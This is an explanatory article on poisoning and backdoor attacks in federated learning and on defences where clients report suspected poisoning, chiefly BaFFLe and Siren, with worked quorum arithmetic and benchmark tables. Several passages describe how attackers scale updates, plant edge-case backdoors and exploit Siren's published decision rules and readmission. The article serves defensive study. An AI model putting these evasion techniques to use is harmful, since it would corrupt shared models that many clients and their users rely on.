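# Client reports of poisoning in federated learning: how reliable they are and how to reward accurate ones

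## Federated learning, poisoning and why clients are asked to report

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared global model. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the method's users: Google for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies for drug discovery.

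The privacy that makes federated learning attractive also makes dishonest clients harder to detect. A client can send a corrupted result, which is called poisoning, and the server has little to check it against because it never sees the client's data. Most defences rely on the server to detect poisoning. In a smaller group of defences, clients test the model, or one another's contributions, on their private data and report whether something looks wrong. These reports can give the server information it has no other way to get. But a client may be mistaken, lazy or colluding with the attacker, and an honest client needs a reason to make the effort.

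### One round of training

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each chosen client trains the model for a few passes over its own data, which shifts the parameters a little, and sends back the new parameters. Sending the update, meaning the difference between the new parameters and the old ones, comes to the same thing. The server then averages what it receives, with more weight for clients that hold more data:

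w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here w′ is the next global model, wₖ is the model that client k trained, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total across the participating clients.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 2.0, and three clients. A holds 100 examples, B 300 and C 600, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Local training moves the parameter to 2.4 at A, 2.2 at B and 1.9 at C. The new global value is 0.24 + 0.66 + 1.14 = 2.04. The clients' updates are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, and their weighted sum is +0.04.

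Now suppose A is malicious and wants the parameter at −5. The weighted updates of B and C happen to cancel, so A needs to contribute −7. Its weight is 0.1, so it sends an update of −70, which works because the formula doesn't limit the size of an update. Cao and colleagues state the general result that a single malicious client can manipulate federated averaging arbitrarily.

### Kinds of poisoning

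Some attackers want to ruin the model for everyone. In label flipping, a client trains normally but on wrong labels. Often, class l, out of L classes numbered from zero, is relabelled as L − l − 1, so when classifying the ten digits, images of a 3 are labelled 6. In sign flipping, a client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by a negative constant, which pushes the global model in the opposite direction. Both attacks are crude but effective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences and found that sign flipping was among the three most damaging of the attacks that manipulate updates.

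Targeted attacks spoil the model only for certain classes or inputs, and a backdoor is the stealthiest version. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker trains on a mix of correct and backdoor examples, then scales up the update so that it survives the averaging, much as client A did above. A single attacker selected for one round brought the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised clients achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who could only tamper with training data needed 400 clients to do the same.

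Client reports are more likely to catch sign flipping than a backdoor. If sign flipping cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, any client with a few hundred test examples will notice. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, and only the attacker knows which inputs trigger it, so a client looking for one has to rely on side effects, if there are any.

### Why the server struggles alone

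The server's most basic handicap is that it has nothing to test the model on. Some defences give it a root dataset, a small collection of trusted examples. That isn't always possible, as Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, point out, because representative examples may resemble the clients' private data and so raise the very privacy concern that federated learning is supposed to avoid. ("Byzantine" is the literature's word for a client that may send anything at all.)

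Without test data, the server can still compare the updates with one another. Three server-side defences turn up again and again as baselines in experiments:

- Krum keeps the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, by total squared distance, and drops the rest.
- Coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the median of the clients' values.
- FLTrust has the server compute its own update on a root dataset, rescales every client's update to the same length, and weights each one by how closely its direction matches the server's.

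Using the median would stop the attack in the three-client example, because the median of −70, +0.2 and −0.1 is −0.1. But the median can also distort the result when nobody attacks. If A is honest, the median of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1 is +0.2, five times the proper weighted average.

That loss of accuracy grows when clients' data differ, or are "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). A phone's data reflect its owner's habits, and a hospital's scans reflect the patients of its region, so honest updates point in different directions. In the example, client C pulled against A and B even though it was honest. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), on such data Krum may swing between subgroups of honest clients or treat a centrally placed attack as the honest consensus. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the standing loss of accuracy the "robustness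 tax" and observes that Krum discards a fixed number of clients whether or not any are malicious.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The figures below are test accuracies in percent, averaged over the benchmark's attacks that manipulate updates, on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In these runs the clients sent an update after each training step.

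| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

On non-IID data, Krum did worse than no defence at all. FLTrust held up best, but its server trained on data from the same distribution as the clients', which may not be possible in a real deployment. The collapse on MNIST is more striking because Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, regard that dataset as intrinsically robust to poisoning. They surveyed 50 defence papers and found that around 30% used only MNIST and 40% used simplistic attacks. These weaknesses are a reason for caution about the experiments on client reports too.

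Many of these rules also require the number of malicious clients to tolerate to be set in advance. Chen and colleagues proved that the result can be arbitrarily bad if this number is too low. Setting it higher than necessary reduces accuracy, because when m of n clients are malicious and the rule is set to tolerate M, the best achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to M / (n − m − M). With 100 clients and no attackers, raising M from 10 to 40 makes this factor six times as large.

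Secure aggregation takes away even the chance to compare. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed it because updates leak: in a common kind of word-prediction model, the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words a person typed. In their protocol each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 57, A and C on 12, and B and C on 31. The weighted updates from the honest example are +0.04, +0.06 and −0.06. A sends 0.04 + 57 + 12 = 69.04, B sends 0.06 − 57 + 31 = −25.94, and C sends −0.06 − 12 − 31 = −43.06. Each number is meaningless alone, but the masks cancel and the sum is the correct 0.04. (The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that masked values look perfectly random.)

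If A had sent its poisoned update, the masked number would have been 62, which looks no more unusual than 69.04. The total would have jumped to about −7, but the server could not have told which client caused it. A subtle backdoor might not change the total noticeably. Krum, median and FLTrust all need individual updates, so they can't be used with this form of secure aggregation.

### What a report is

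Clients hold the real, labelled, varied data that the server lacks, and they receive the global model anyway. In *Siren*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021) also argue for involving clients because, when only the server defends against poisoning, honest clients have to accept a corrupted global model.

The simplest report is one bit. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server asks certain clients, called validators, to run a test. Each validator sends 0 for "clean" or 1 for "poisoned", and the server rejects the model if the number of 1s reaches a quorum. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) uses the same coding and calls a 1 an alarm. A client that raises no alarm is silent.

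Two numbers describe how good a client is at reporting poisoning. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the client raises an alarm when there is poisoning, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it raises one when there is none. The value of its reports depends on the gap between h and f. A client that always raises an alarm has a hit rate of 1 but also a false-alarm rate of 1, so its alarms give the server no information.

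Suppose attackers poison 5% of rounds, and a client has h = 0.8 and f = 0.1. In 1,000 rounds it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of this fairly good reporter's alarms are correct. If a second client with the same rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first client's, the probability that the round is poisoned rises to 77%. This increase depends heavily on independence, which is the first thing an attacker with several clients will break.

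A client's h also depends on the attack and on the client's data. The same client may catch every sign-flipping attack but miss every backdoor, and a client with no pictures of cars is unlikely to notice that the model makes mistakes on cars. In practice the server doesn't know h or f, and estimating them from past reports is a separate problem.

### Reporting on a model or on a client

A client can report on the global model or on another client's update. The two look similar and have quite different consequences.

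Testing the global model discloses nothing new, since every participating client gets a copy. It also works alongside secure aggregation, which is why Andreina and colleagues chose it. But when a client raises an alarm, the server can't tell which client to exclude. It can discard the round, including the honest clients' work, but the attacker can try again.

A report on an individual update identifies a suspected attacker, but the validator has to see the update to make the report, and updates leak private data. A malicious validator can also falsely accuse an honest competitor to get it removed. Non-IID data make such an accusation easy to believe, because an unusual client's update does look odd when tested on another client's data.

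### How reports go wrong

Many inaccurate reports come from honest clients. A client with few examples, or with examples of only a few classes, will misjudge some models. Andreina and colleagues consider these errors unavoidable when data are unevenly distributed across clients, and argue that a simple majority vote would therefore give malicious clients a considerable advantage.

A malicious client can lie in two ways. It can report that a clean model is poisoned, and if the server believes enough of these false alarms, training stalls. It can also report that a poisoned model is clean, which helps hide the attack. The second lie is hard to catch because the client's reports may be identical to those of a lazy client that never runs the test and always sends 0.

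Laziness usually gets too little attention. Testing a model uses computing time and battery, and where poisoning is rare, "clean" is nearly always the right answer. In the example above, the careful client is right in 89.5% of rounds, while a client that sends 0 every time without testing is right in 95%. A server that paid only for correct reports would therefore pay the lazy client more.

Clients can also collude by agreeing in advance on what to report. Ten coordinated reports of poisoning look like ten pieces of evidence but provide at most one. Colluders can vouch for one another too, which undermines any method that judges clients by how well their reports agree with those of other clients.

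Every scheme that relies on client reports therefore needs a way to judge whether a report is credible and a way to reward accurate ones. Judging credibility is hard because the server usually can't check a report against the truth. As for rewards, Xie and colleagues note that clients are typically reluctant even to take part in training without sufficient payment, and testing is extra work. A better global model is a weak reward for reporting, since clients that stay silent receive it too.

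## BaFFLe: clients vote on the global model

BaFFLe was not the first scheme to use clients as testers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, have the server average each round's updates in small groups, so that 50 updates become ten "sub-models" of five updates each. The server sends each sub-model to a few clients that had no part in it. They check on their own data which classes it gets right, and they answer in ones and zeros, because a malicious client asked for a score could send an absurdly high one for a poisoned sub-model. If r of the e testers raise an alarm (r being at least 1), the server multiplies the sub-model's weight by

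c = 0.5 · max(1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)², 0)

With three testers, as in the experiments, one alarm halves a sub-model's weight and two reduce it to zero. This makes poisoning hard to hide. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the probability that a poisoned sub-model goes to three malicious testers is 0.0003. But one false alarm halves the influence of five clients at once.

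An average of five updates still reveals more about each client than an average of fifty, so Zhao and colleagues add random noise to the sub-models before sending them out. BaFFLe avoids this problem by having clients test only the finished global model, and it replaces graded weights with a single decision to accept or reject.

### How a vote works

Before adopting a new global model at the end of a round, the server picks n validators at random and sends them that model and the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted. The validators need the old models for comparison. If the new model misclassifies 12% of trucks, it may have been poisoned, or the earlier models may have been just as bad at trucks.

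A validator measures two error rates for each class on its own data: the share of its examples that belong to the class but the model misclassifies, and the share that the model wrongly puts into the class. It measures these rates for each model in turn and records how they change from one model to the next. With ten classes, each step between models gives 20 numbers, which the validator treats as a point in 20-dimensional space. The ℓ + 1 old models give ℓ points, and the step to the new model gives one more.

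Suppose a validator has 500 images. The last accepted model misclassified 5 of its cars and mistook 4 other images for birds. The new model misclassifies 15 cars and mistakes 14 images for birds. Both error rates have risen by 10/500, or 0.02, whereas they change by perhaps 0.004 in an ordinary round. The validator may have no pictures of the striped cars that the attacker wants the model to classify as birds, but it notices the attack because the poisoning also makes the model misclassify more ordinary cars.

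The validator computes the new point's local outlier factor to judge whether the point is unusual. This standard measure compares how densely other points surround a given point with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the densities are similar, and a value well above 1 means the point is isolated. Unlike a fixed limit, the measure adapts to how much the error rates have been varying, so a jump that would be ordinary after erratic rounds stands out after twenty stable ones.

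The validator raises an alarm if the new point's factor exceeds the average factor of the last ℓ/4 accepted updates, or five updates when ℓ = 20. Clean updates will sometimes exceed this average too, so the vote has to tolerate some false alarms.

If at least q validators raise an alarm, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one. Otherwise it accepts the new model. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server can count a missing response as a vote to accept, so an attacker's accomplice can go offline instead of lying.

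### How large the quorum must be

Let n_M of the n validators be liars working for the attacker. They raise alarms on clean models and stay silent on poisoned ones. Suppose for now that honest validators never make mistakes. On a clean model, the only alarms come from the n_M liars, so q has to be larger than n_M or they could block training by themselves. On a poisoned model, the only alarms come from the n − n_M honest validators, so q can't be larger than that. Together:

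n_M < q ≤ n − n_M

With three liars among ten validators, any quorum from 4 to 7 works. A suitable quorum exists as long as fewer than half of the validators lie.

Honest validators do make mistakes, though. Let ρ be the share of them that judge correctly. A clean model now draws alarms from the liars and from the honest validators that are wrong, while a poisoned model draws them only from the honest validators that are right:

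n_M + (1 − ρ)(n − n_M) < q ≤ ρ(n − n_M)

The left side equals n − ρ(n − n_M), so there is room for a quorum only if

ρ > n / (2(n − n_M))

With no liars, more than half of the honest validators must be right. With two liars among ten, it takes more than 62.5%, and with four, more than 83%. (Readers who go to the original should know that Andreina and colleagues introduce ρ as the share of honest validators that err. Their inequalities only work if it is the share that are right.)

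A single ρ treats missed poisoning and false alarms as equally common. Putting the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f in its place gives

n_M + f(n − n_M) < q ≤ h(n − n_M)

which leaves room for a quorum only if n_M < n(h − f) / (1 + h − f). So the number of liars that a vote can withstand depends on the gap between h and f. For validators with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, ten votes can withstand just over four liars on paper.

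On paper, because h(n − n_M) is only the average number of correct alarms, and any one vote can come out higher or lower. Take ten validators, a quorum of 5 and the same h and f, and let honest validators err independently of one another. With two liars, the server rejects a poisoned model if at least 5 of the 8 honest validators notice the poisoning, which happens about 94% of the time. It rejects a clean model if at least 3 of the 8 are mistaken, since the liars supply the other two alarms. That happens about 4% of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of liars gives:

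| Liars among 10 validators | Poisoned model rejected | Clean model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 94% | 4% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 4 | 66% | 47% |

When four clients lie, the vote is nearly useless, even though they are a minority. Raising the quorum to 6 would cut the share of clean models rejected to 11%, but the server would then catch only 26% of poisoned ones.

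Even with just two lying clients, over 40% of the models the server rejects can be clean. If attackers poison 5% of 1,000 rounds, the server rejects about 47 poisoned models and 36 clean ones, which is about 4% of all the clean models.

Andreina and colleagues assume that malicious clients are a minority in every round. Random selection makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a random draw of ten validators includes two malicious clients on average. But about 11% of draws include at least four, and about 2.5% include at least five, enough to meet a quorum of five without any honest votes. An attacker can keep submitting poisoned updates until the draw is favourable.

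A one-bit vote also discards information about how bad the model looked. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) keeps that information by having clients report their loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers. The server averages the reports and rolls the model back if the average is more than 25% above that of the last approved model. Like BaFFLe, this works alongside secure aggregation. But averaging gives a liar far more power than BaFFLe's vote, in which each client can raise at most one alarm. Suppose nine clients report and the last approved loss was 0.8. If eight honestly report 0.8 again and one falsely reports 3.0, the average is 1.04, which is above the limit of 1.0, so the server discards a clean model. It also lowers the reputation of every client that trained in that round.

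### What the experiments found

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and with 3,550 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. In each round, ten clients trained and ten voted. On CIFAR-10, a single attacking client trained the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, the attacker relabelled one entire class as another. None of the validators had any of the attacker's backdoor examples.

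The researchers compared three arrangements: clients voting alone, the server running the same test alone on a small dataset of its own, and both together, with the server casting one extra vote. The server held 10% of the CIFAR-10 data and 1% of the FEMNIST data. They also tried look-back windows (ℓ) of 10, 20 and 30 models. The table gives error rates in percent for a quorum of 5. A false positive is a clean model that the defence rejected, and a false negative is a poisoned model that it accepted.

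| Dataset and window | False positives: clients / server / both | False negatives: clients / server / both |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 0.7 / 19.3 / 2.1 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 2.1 / 11.4 / 2.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 0 / 15.8 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 10 |
| FEMNIST, 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| FEMNIST, 20 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| FEMNIST, 30 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

With a window of 20, the vote caught every attack and rarely rejected a clean model. But the researchers did only five runs, each with three poisoned updates, so the false-negative rate of zero is based on at most 15 attacks.

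Voting reduces false alarms. The fairest comparison comes from a CIFAR-10 run in which the server held 1% of the data, about as much as one client. The server alone rejected 13.6% of clean models, while the clients' vote rejected 2.9%. If ten validators with a false-alarm rate of 13.6% erred independently, five or more would raise an alarm on only about 0.6% of clean models. The measured 2.9% is noisy, but one would expect it to be higher than 0.6% if validators that test the same model against the same history tend to make the same mistakes.

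Shared mistakes were most extreme on FEMNIST with a window of 10, where all three arrangements missed every attack. The test didn't work with so short a history, so adding more voters who relied on it didn't help. On CIFAR-10, the clients' vote missed 60% of attacks with a window of 30. Andreina and colleagues think a longer history may contain too many small outliers, which makes a new one harder to notice. They chose a window of 20 after seeing these results, but a server in a real deployment would have to choose without knowing which past rounds had been poisoned.

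The quorum mattered less. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate was close to zero for any quorum up to 7, but false positives rose slightly at the lowest quorums, so the researchers recommend a value from 5 to 7. On FEMNIST, every quorum from 3 to 9 gave perfect results because all the validators noticed the attack, which relabelled a whole class and was therefore easy to detect.

BaFFLe also depends on the models in its history being clean. To test it with a poisoned history, the researchers ran attacks at rounds 100 and 300, before turning the defence on at around round 500. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor disappeared from the partly trained model within about a round, while on FEMNIST it faded more slowly. Once turned on, the defence missed only one of the later attacks.

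The most demanding experiment used an attacker that knew how BaFFLe works, ran the validators' test on its own data, and submitted only updates that passed. The experiment covered three ways of dividing the data between server and clients. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the splits, clients alone missed a ninth in one split, and the joint vote missed none. Passing the test on its own data didn't let the attacker predict how the model would behave on everyone else's.

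These attacks still came fairly close to succeeding. Most drew alarms from five or more validators, which the researchers take to mean that at most half of the honest validators judge wrongly. They then use the formula n_M < (1 − ρ)n / (2 − ρ), where ρ is now the share that errs, to estimate that BaFFLe can withstand up to 3 liars among 10 validators. This estimate is optimistic because the formula leaves out false alarms from honest validators and the requirement that a quorum be a whole number. With three liars, the quorum must be at least 4 to stop them from rejecting clean models on their own. If half of the seven honest validators notice an attack, they raise 3.5 alarms on average, which isn't enough. And with a quorum of 5, an attack that exactly five of ten honest validators would notice gets through if a liar replaces one of those five.

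Andreina and colleagues describe no experiment in which validators lied. They accounted for lying validators only when choosing the quorum, so BaFFLe's resistance to them has only been calculated. The experiments did show that honest validators' mistakes were manageable.

BaFFLe did worse in a test by Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), reported in *CrowdGuard*. They used an attack that trains the poisoned model to stay close to a normal one, and the resulting backdoor worked on 80% of the inputs meant to trigger it. The conditions weren't ideal for BaFFLe, because the test began at round 100, when the model was far from mature, with 30 attack-free rounds to build up a history. Rieger and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence. Their main objection, which doesn't depend on the details of the test, is that BaFFLe works only if a backdoor changes the model's predictions on ordinary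 data, and a careful attacker tries to avoid such changes. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the method of Zhao and colleagues, which also looks only at final predictions, failed completely, with a backdoor accuracy of 100%.

### What validators can't see

If a poisoned model makes the same predictions on a validator's data as a clean one would, the validator cannot tell them apart and raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so h = f. If this is true of all the validators, the server rejects poisoned and clean models at the same rate, whatever the quorum and however many validators there are.

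*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker can aim for this. Its "edge-case" backdoors target inputs that are easy to classify but rare, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the poisoned model labels as trucks. Suppose one image in 10,000 is of the targeted kind and each validator has 500 images, about as many as a client in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Each validator then has a 95% chance of having no such image, and there is a 61% chance that none of the ten validators has one. Having one wouldn't help much, since a single extra error among 500 images looks like ordinary fluctuation. Wang and colleagues didn't test BaFFLe, and their attack may still have side effects that validators could notice. They also proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard in general, so an efficient test that works for every model is very unlikely.

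The problem starts well before that extreme, because validators that can't detect a backdoor can outvote those that can. Suppose all ten validators vote honestly, but the backdoor affects only cars and only four of them have pictures of cars. Those four have a hit rate of 0.8, while the other six have a hit rate of 0.1, the same as their false-alarm rate. With a quorum of 5, the server rejects the poisoned model only 24% of the time.

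Zhao and colleagues deal with this by choosing validators according to their data. Each client tells the server which classes it has enough examples of (more than 100 pictures of cars, for instance), and the server sends each sub-model to clients that can judge the relevant classes. In the example, ten validators that all have pictures of cars would catch the backdoor 99% of the time. However, clients must reveal something about their private data, and a malicious client can lie about which classes it has. The method also doesn't help with rare inputs within a class, because a client can have hundreds of pictures of planes but none of Southwest planes.

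Another approach is to ask validators what they found as well as whether they found something. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system without a server, where participants exchange updates directly with their neighbours. A participant that suspects an update tries to reconstruct the pixel pattern that triggers the backdoor. It then asks the sender's other neighbours for their reconstructions, and rejects the update only if enough of them match its own. This works because neighbours reconstruct similar patterns when the backdoor is real, but different, random-looking ones when it is a false alarm. With CIFAR-10 images divided very unevenly among them, participants rejected 82% of all updates when they acted on their own suspicions, and 14% when they also required matches.

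The required number of matches, like BaFFLe's quorum, has a lower and an upper limit. It must exceed the expected number of attackers, so that they can't frame an honest participant, and it must be low enough for the honest neighbours to reach without the attackers' help. Unlike Andreina and colleagues, Biswas and colleagues included liars in their experiments, but these liars sent random patterns, which are the easiest lies for matching to catch. The method works only for triggers that consist of a small patch added to an image, so it doesn't work on a backdoor like the striped cars.

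### Equal votes and no reward

BaFFLe counts every vote equally, regardless of how many examples a validator has, how varied they are, or how accurate its past votes were. The server doesn't weight votes by past reliability or filter out suspicious ones before counting, though it could do either.

No one can check a vote either, because it depends on data that only the validator has. In *PoCQ* (2026), a scheme for training without a central server, validators publish the measurements behind their votes, and the system permanently removes a validator whose vote contradicts its own measurements. Some of those measurements concern the size of an update, and anyone can recompute them from public records. A BaFFLe validator could publish its error rates too, but nobody else could recompute them, so a lying validator would only have to invent numbers that fit its vote.

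Validators also earn nothing for voting. With a window of 20, each must download about 200 megabytes of old models, or about 20 megabytes if the server compresses them, and run them on its data. If four of ten validators skip the work and always vote "clean", the server catches 66% of poisoned models, the same as if those four were working for the attacker. If six do so, the remaining four can't reach a quorum of five, and the server accepts every model.

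## Siren: the server checks alarms against its own test data

In Siren, by Guo and colleagues, the server uses a root dataset of 100 labelled examples to decide which alarms to accept, whereas a BaFFLe server has to accept every vote unchecked. Siren doesn't require a quorum, so a single alarm is enough to start an investigation, which may find that the alarm was false.

### The client's side

In every round, each participating client compares the new global model with the model it trained itself in the previous round. It measures the accuracy of both on a small part of its data that it has set aside for testing. If the global model passes the comparison, the client raises no alarm and trains the global model as usual. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and continues training its own previous model.

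Suppose a client's own model is right on 88% of its test images and the new global model on only 35%. The client raises an alarm, trains its own model for five more passes over its data and sends the result to the server. It doesn't need to download old models. Whatever the server decides, the client doesn't have to use the poisoned model, whereas a BaFFLe validator that loses the vote does.

### The server's four cases

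Guo and colleagues distinguish four cases. In the first two, no client raises an alarm, so the server can't tell them apart. Either nothing is wrong, or an attacker has just sent its first poisoned update, which no client could have noticed because clients only test the previous round's result. The server averages the new updates without testing them. If one was poisoned, the clients should notice in the next round.

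If any clients raise alarms, the server reconstructs the new model of each client that raised one and tests it on the root dataset. The server's next step depends on whether these models are about equally accurate, meaning that all are less than 10 percentage points below the best.

If the models from the clients that raised alarms have similar accuracies, those clients are presumably all honest or all malicious. To tell which, the server also tests the silent clients' models. If the best silent client's model is at most 10 points less accurate than the best model from a client that raised an alarm, the server treats the alarms as false. It then keeps the global model and updates it with only the silent clients that are close to the best silent one. If the gap is larger, the server treats the alarms as true, rolls back to the previous global model, and uses only the updates from the clients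 that raised alarms.

If the accuracies diverge, the server infers that both honest and malicious clients are raising alarms. Siren assumes that honest clients do so only when the model is poisoned, so the server rolls the model back. It keeps the clients that raised alarms and whose accuracy is close to the best, and ignores all silent clients without testing them.

The table shows four invented rounds with ten clients. Clients 1 to 6 are honest, and clients 7 to 10 are malicious. The figures are accuracies on the root dataset, in percent.

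| Round | Alarming clients | Silent clients | Server's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, true alarm | 1–6: 84 to 88 | 7–10: 25 to 40 | Roll back, use 1–6 |
| Similar, false alarm | 7–10: 30 to 36 | 1–6: 85 to 89 | Keep the model, use 1–6 |
| Divergent, true alarm | 1–6: 84 to 88; 7–10: 25 to 40 | None | Roll back, use 1–6 |
| Divergent, false alarm | 9: 88; 10: 30 | 1–8: not tested | Roll back, use 9 only |

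The server judges the first three rounds correctly. In the fourth, the global model is clean, but two of the ten clients, 9 and 10, raise alarms. Client 9 sends a good update and client 10 a bad one, so the accuracies diverge and the server treats the alarms as true. It excludes all six honest clients and builds the next model from client 9's update alone. That update scores well on 100 ordinary images but may contain a backdoor.

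The test for similar accuracies has the same kind of weakness. Suppose that in the first round of the table, client 7 stays silent but sends a good update that scores 86. The best model from a silent client is then only 2 points behind the best model from a client that raised an alarm, so the server dismisses six correct alarms and uses only client 7's update. An honest client that missed the poisoning could cause the same mistake if its own training happened to repair the model.

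Both attacks follow from the published decision rules. Guo and colleagues didn't test either one, and they assume that attackers don't know how the server combines updates, which is hard to guarantee for a published defence.

### The angle test and the rollback

The server also treats an update as malicious if it points more than 90 degrees away from the most accurate client's update. Sign flipping turns an update by 180 degrees, so this test catches it even if the accuracy check doesn't. Siren uses only the clients' updates for this comparison, whereas FLTrust compares them with an update that the server trained itself.

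An honest update can fail the test when data is non-IID. In the earlier three-client example, honest client C would count as malicious if A had the most accurate model, because A's and C's updates had opposite signs. Honest updates are less likely to be directly opposed when the model has thousands of parameters, and the test helped in the experiments. Without it, the model's accuracy collapsed in some rounds when 80% of clients were malicious.

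The printed rollback formula gives the wrong result. Suppose a parameter was at 2.0 before an attack moved it to −5. An honest client goes back to its own model at 2.1 and trains it to 2.2. Under the printed algorithm, the client sends its difference from the poisoned model, 7.2, and the server adds this to the earlier value of 2.0, which gives 9.2 instead of 2.2. The server should add the difference between the client's new model and the earlier value, which is 0.2. It can easily compute this because it has already reconstructed the client's model to test it.

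### An alarm rule that almost always triggers

Guo and colleagues print the following rule for clients:

stay silent if (global accuracy − own accuracy) ≥ C_c, otherwise raise an alarm

The default C_c is 4 percentage points, so a client whose own model is 90% accurate raises an alarm even if the global model is 91% accurate. The global model would have to reach 94% to prevent the alarm. In the experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the global model ended at 91.46% when nobody attacked. Late in training, any client whose own model scored above about 87.5% would therefore raise an alarm in every round.

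Under this rule, honest clients raise alarms when the model is poisoned, as Guo and colleagues intend, but also when it is clean. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both close to 1, so the server learns almost nothing from an alarm.

The rest of the design suggests that the comparison is reversed. The server's reasoning about false alarms depends on honest clients staying silent when the model is clean. They would do so if they raised alarms only when the global model was clearly worse than their own. CoSIFL (Xie et al.) uses such a rule: a client raises an alarm if global accuracy falls below its own accuracy multiplied by (1 − C_c). With C_c at 0.04, a client whose own model is 90% accurate raises an alarm if global accuracy is below 86.4%.

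Guo and colleagues tried different values of C_c and found that large ones sharply reduced the final model's accuracy. This doesn't show which rule they ran, because raising C_c produces more false alarms under the printed rule and more missed attacks under the reversed one, and either could reduce accuracy.

Siren might work reasonably well even with the printed rule. If honest clients nearly always raise alarms, most rounds resemble the first or third row of the table, and the server picks out the honest clients by their accuracy. The takeover in the fourth row would even become harder, because honest clients would be among those raising alarms. However, the server would keep rolling back clean models, and the protection would come from its accuracy check, since the alarms would carry no information.

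### Penalties and the way back

The server counts how often it has judged each client malicious and bans a client once its count exceeds a limit, C_p. The default limit is 0.45 times the number of clients. With ten clients the limit is 4.5, so the fifth such judgement leads to a ban.

Some of those judgements are wrong because honest clients' data vary, so Guo and colleagues let banned clients return. Each time the server judges a banned client's update to be honest, it lowers the client's count by 0.5, and the client can return once its count is below the limit. A client with a count of 5 needs two good rounds, which take it to 4.5 and then 4.0. In tests with ten clients, the limit had to be about 8 for the best accuracy when bans were permanent, but with readmission a much lower limit worked nearly as well.

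Readmission also helps attackers. A malicious client that returns with a count of 4.0 can attack, get banned, behave well for two rounds and return again, so it can keep attacking in one round out of three.

The limit also scales oddly, because it grows with the number of clients, while a client's count can grow only with the number of rounds. With 200 clients the default limit would be 90, so the server could never ban anyone in a run of 40 rounds.

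The larger problem for an honest client is that mistaken alarms count against it. The server treats every client that raised an alarm as malicious if it decides the alarms are false, and every silent client as malicious if it decides they are true. Even if the server always judges the alarms correctly, it penalises the careful client from the earlier example, whose reports are wrong in 10.5% of rounds, about four times in 40 rounds. It penalises the lazy client that always stays silent only twice, so Siren's penalties favour the lazy client, just as paying for correct reports would.

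Siren doesn't pay for accurate alarms either, although a client that tests the global model can at least avoid training a poisoned one.

### Results, including with a malicious majority

In the main experiments, ten clients trained a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST for 40 rounds. The table shows test accuracy (%) with four malicious clients.

| Defence | IID, sign flipping | IID, label flipping | Non-IID, sign flipping | Non-IID, label flipping |
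|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 90.94 | 90.64 | 88.88 | 89.89 |
| Krum | 88.18 | 87.81 | 84.66 | 85.14 |
| Median | 68.8 | 79.09 | Below 80 | Below 80 |

Without an attack, the accuracy was 91.46% on IID data and 90.53% on non-IID data, so Siren lost at most 1.7 points. Its lead over Krum under sign flipping on IID data was under 3 points. (In their introduction, Guo and colleagues give Krum 89.47%, which would halve that lead.)

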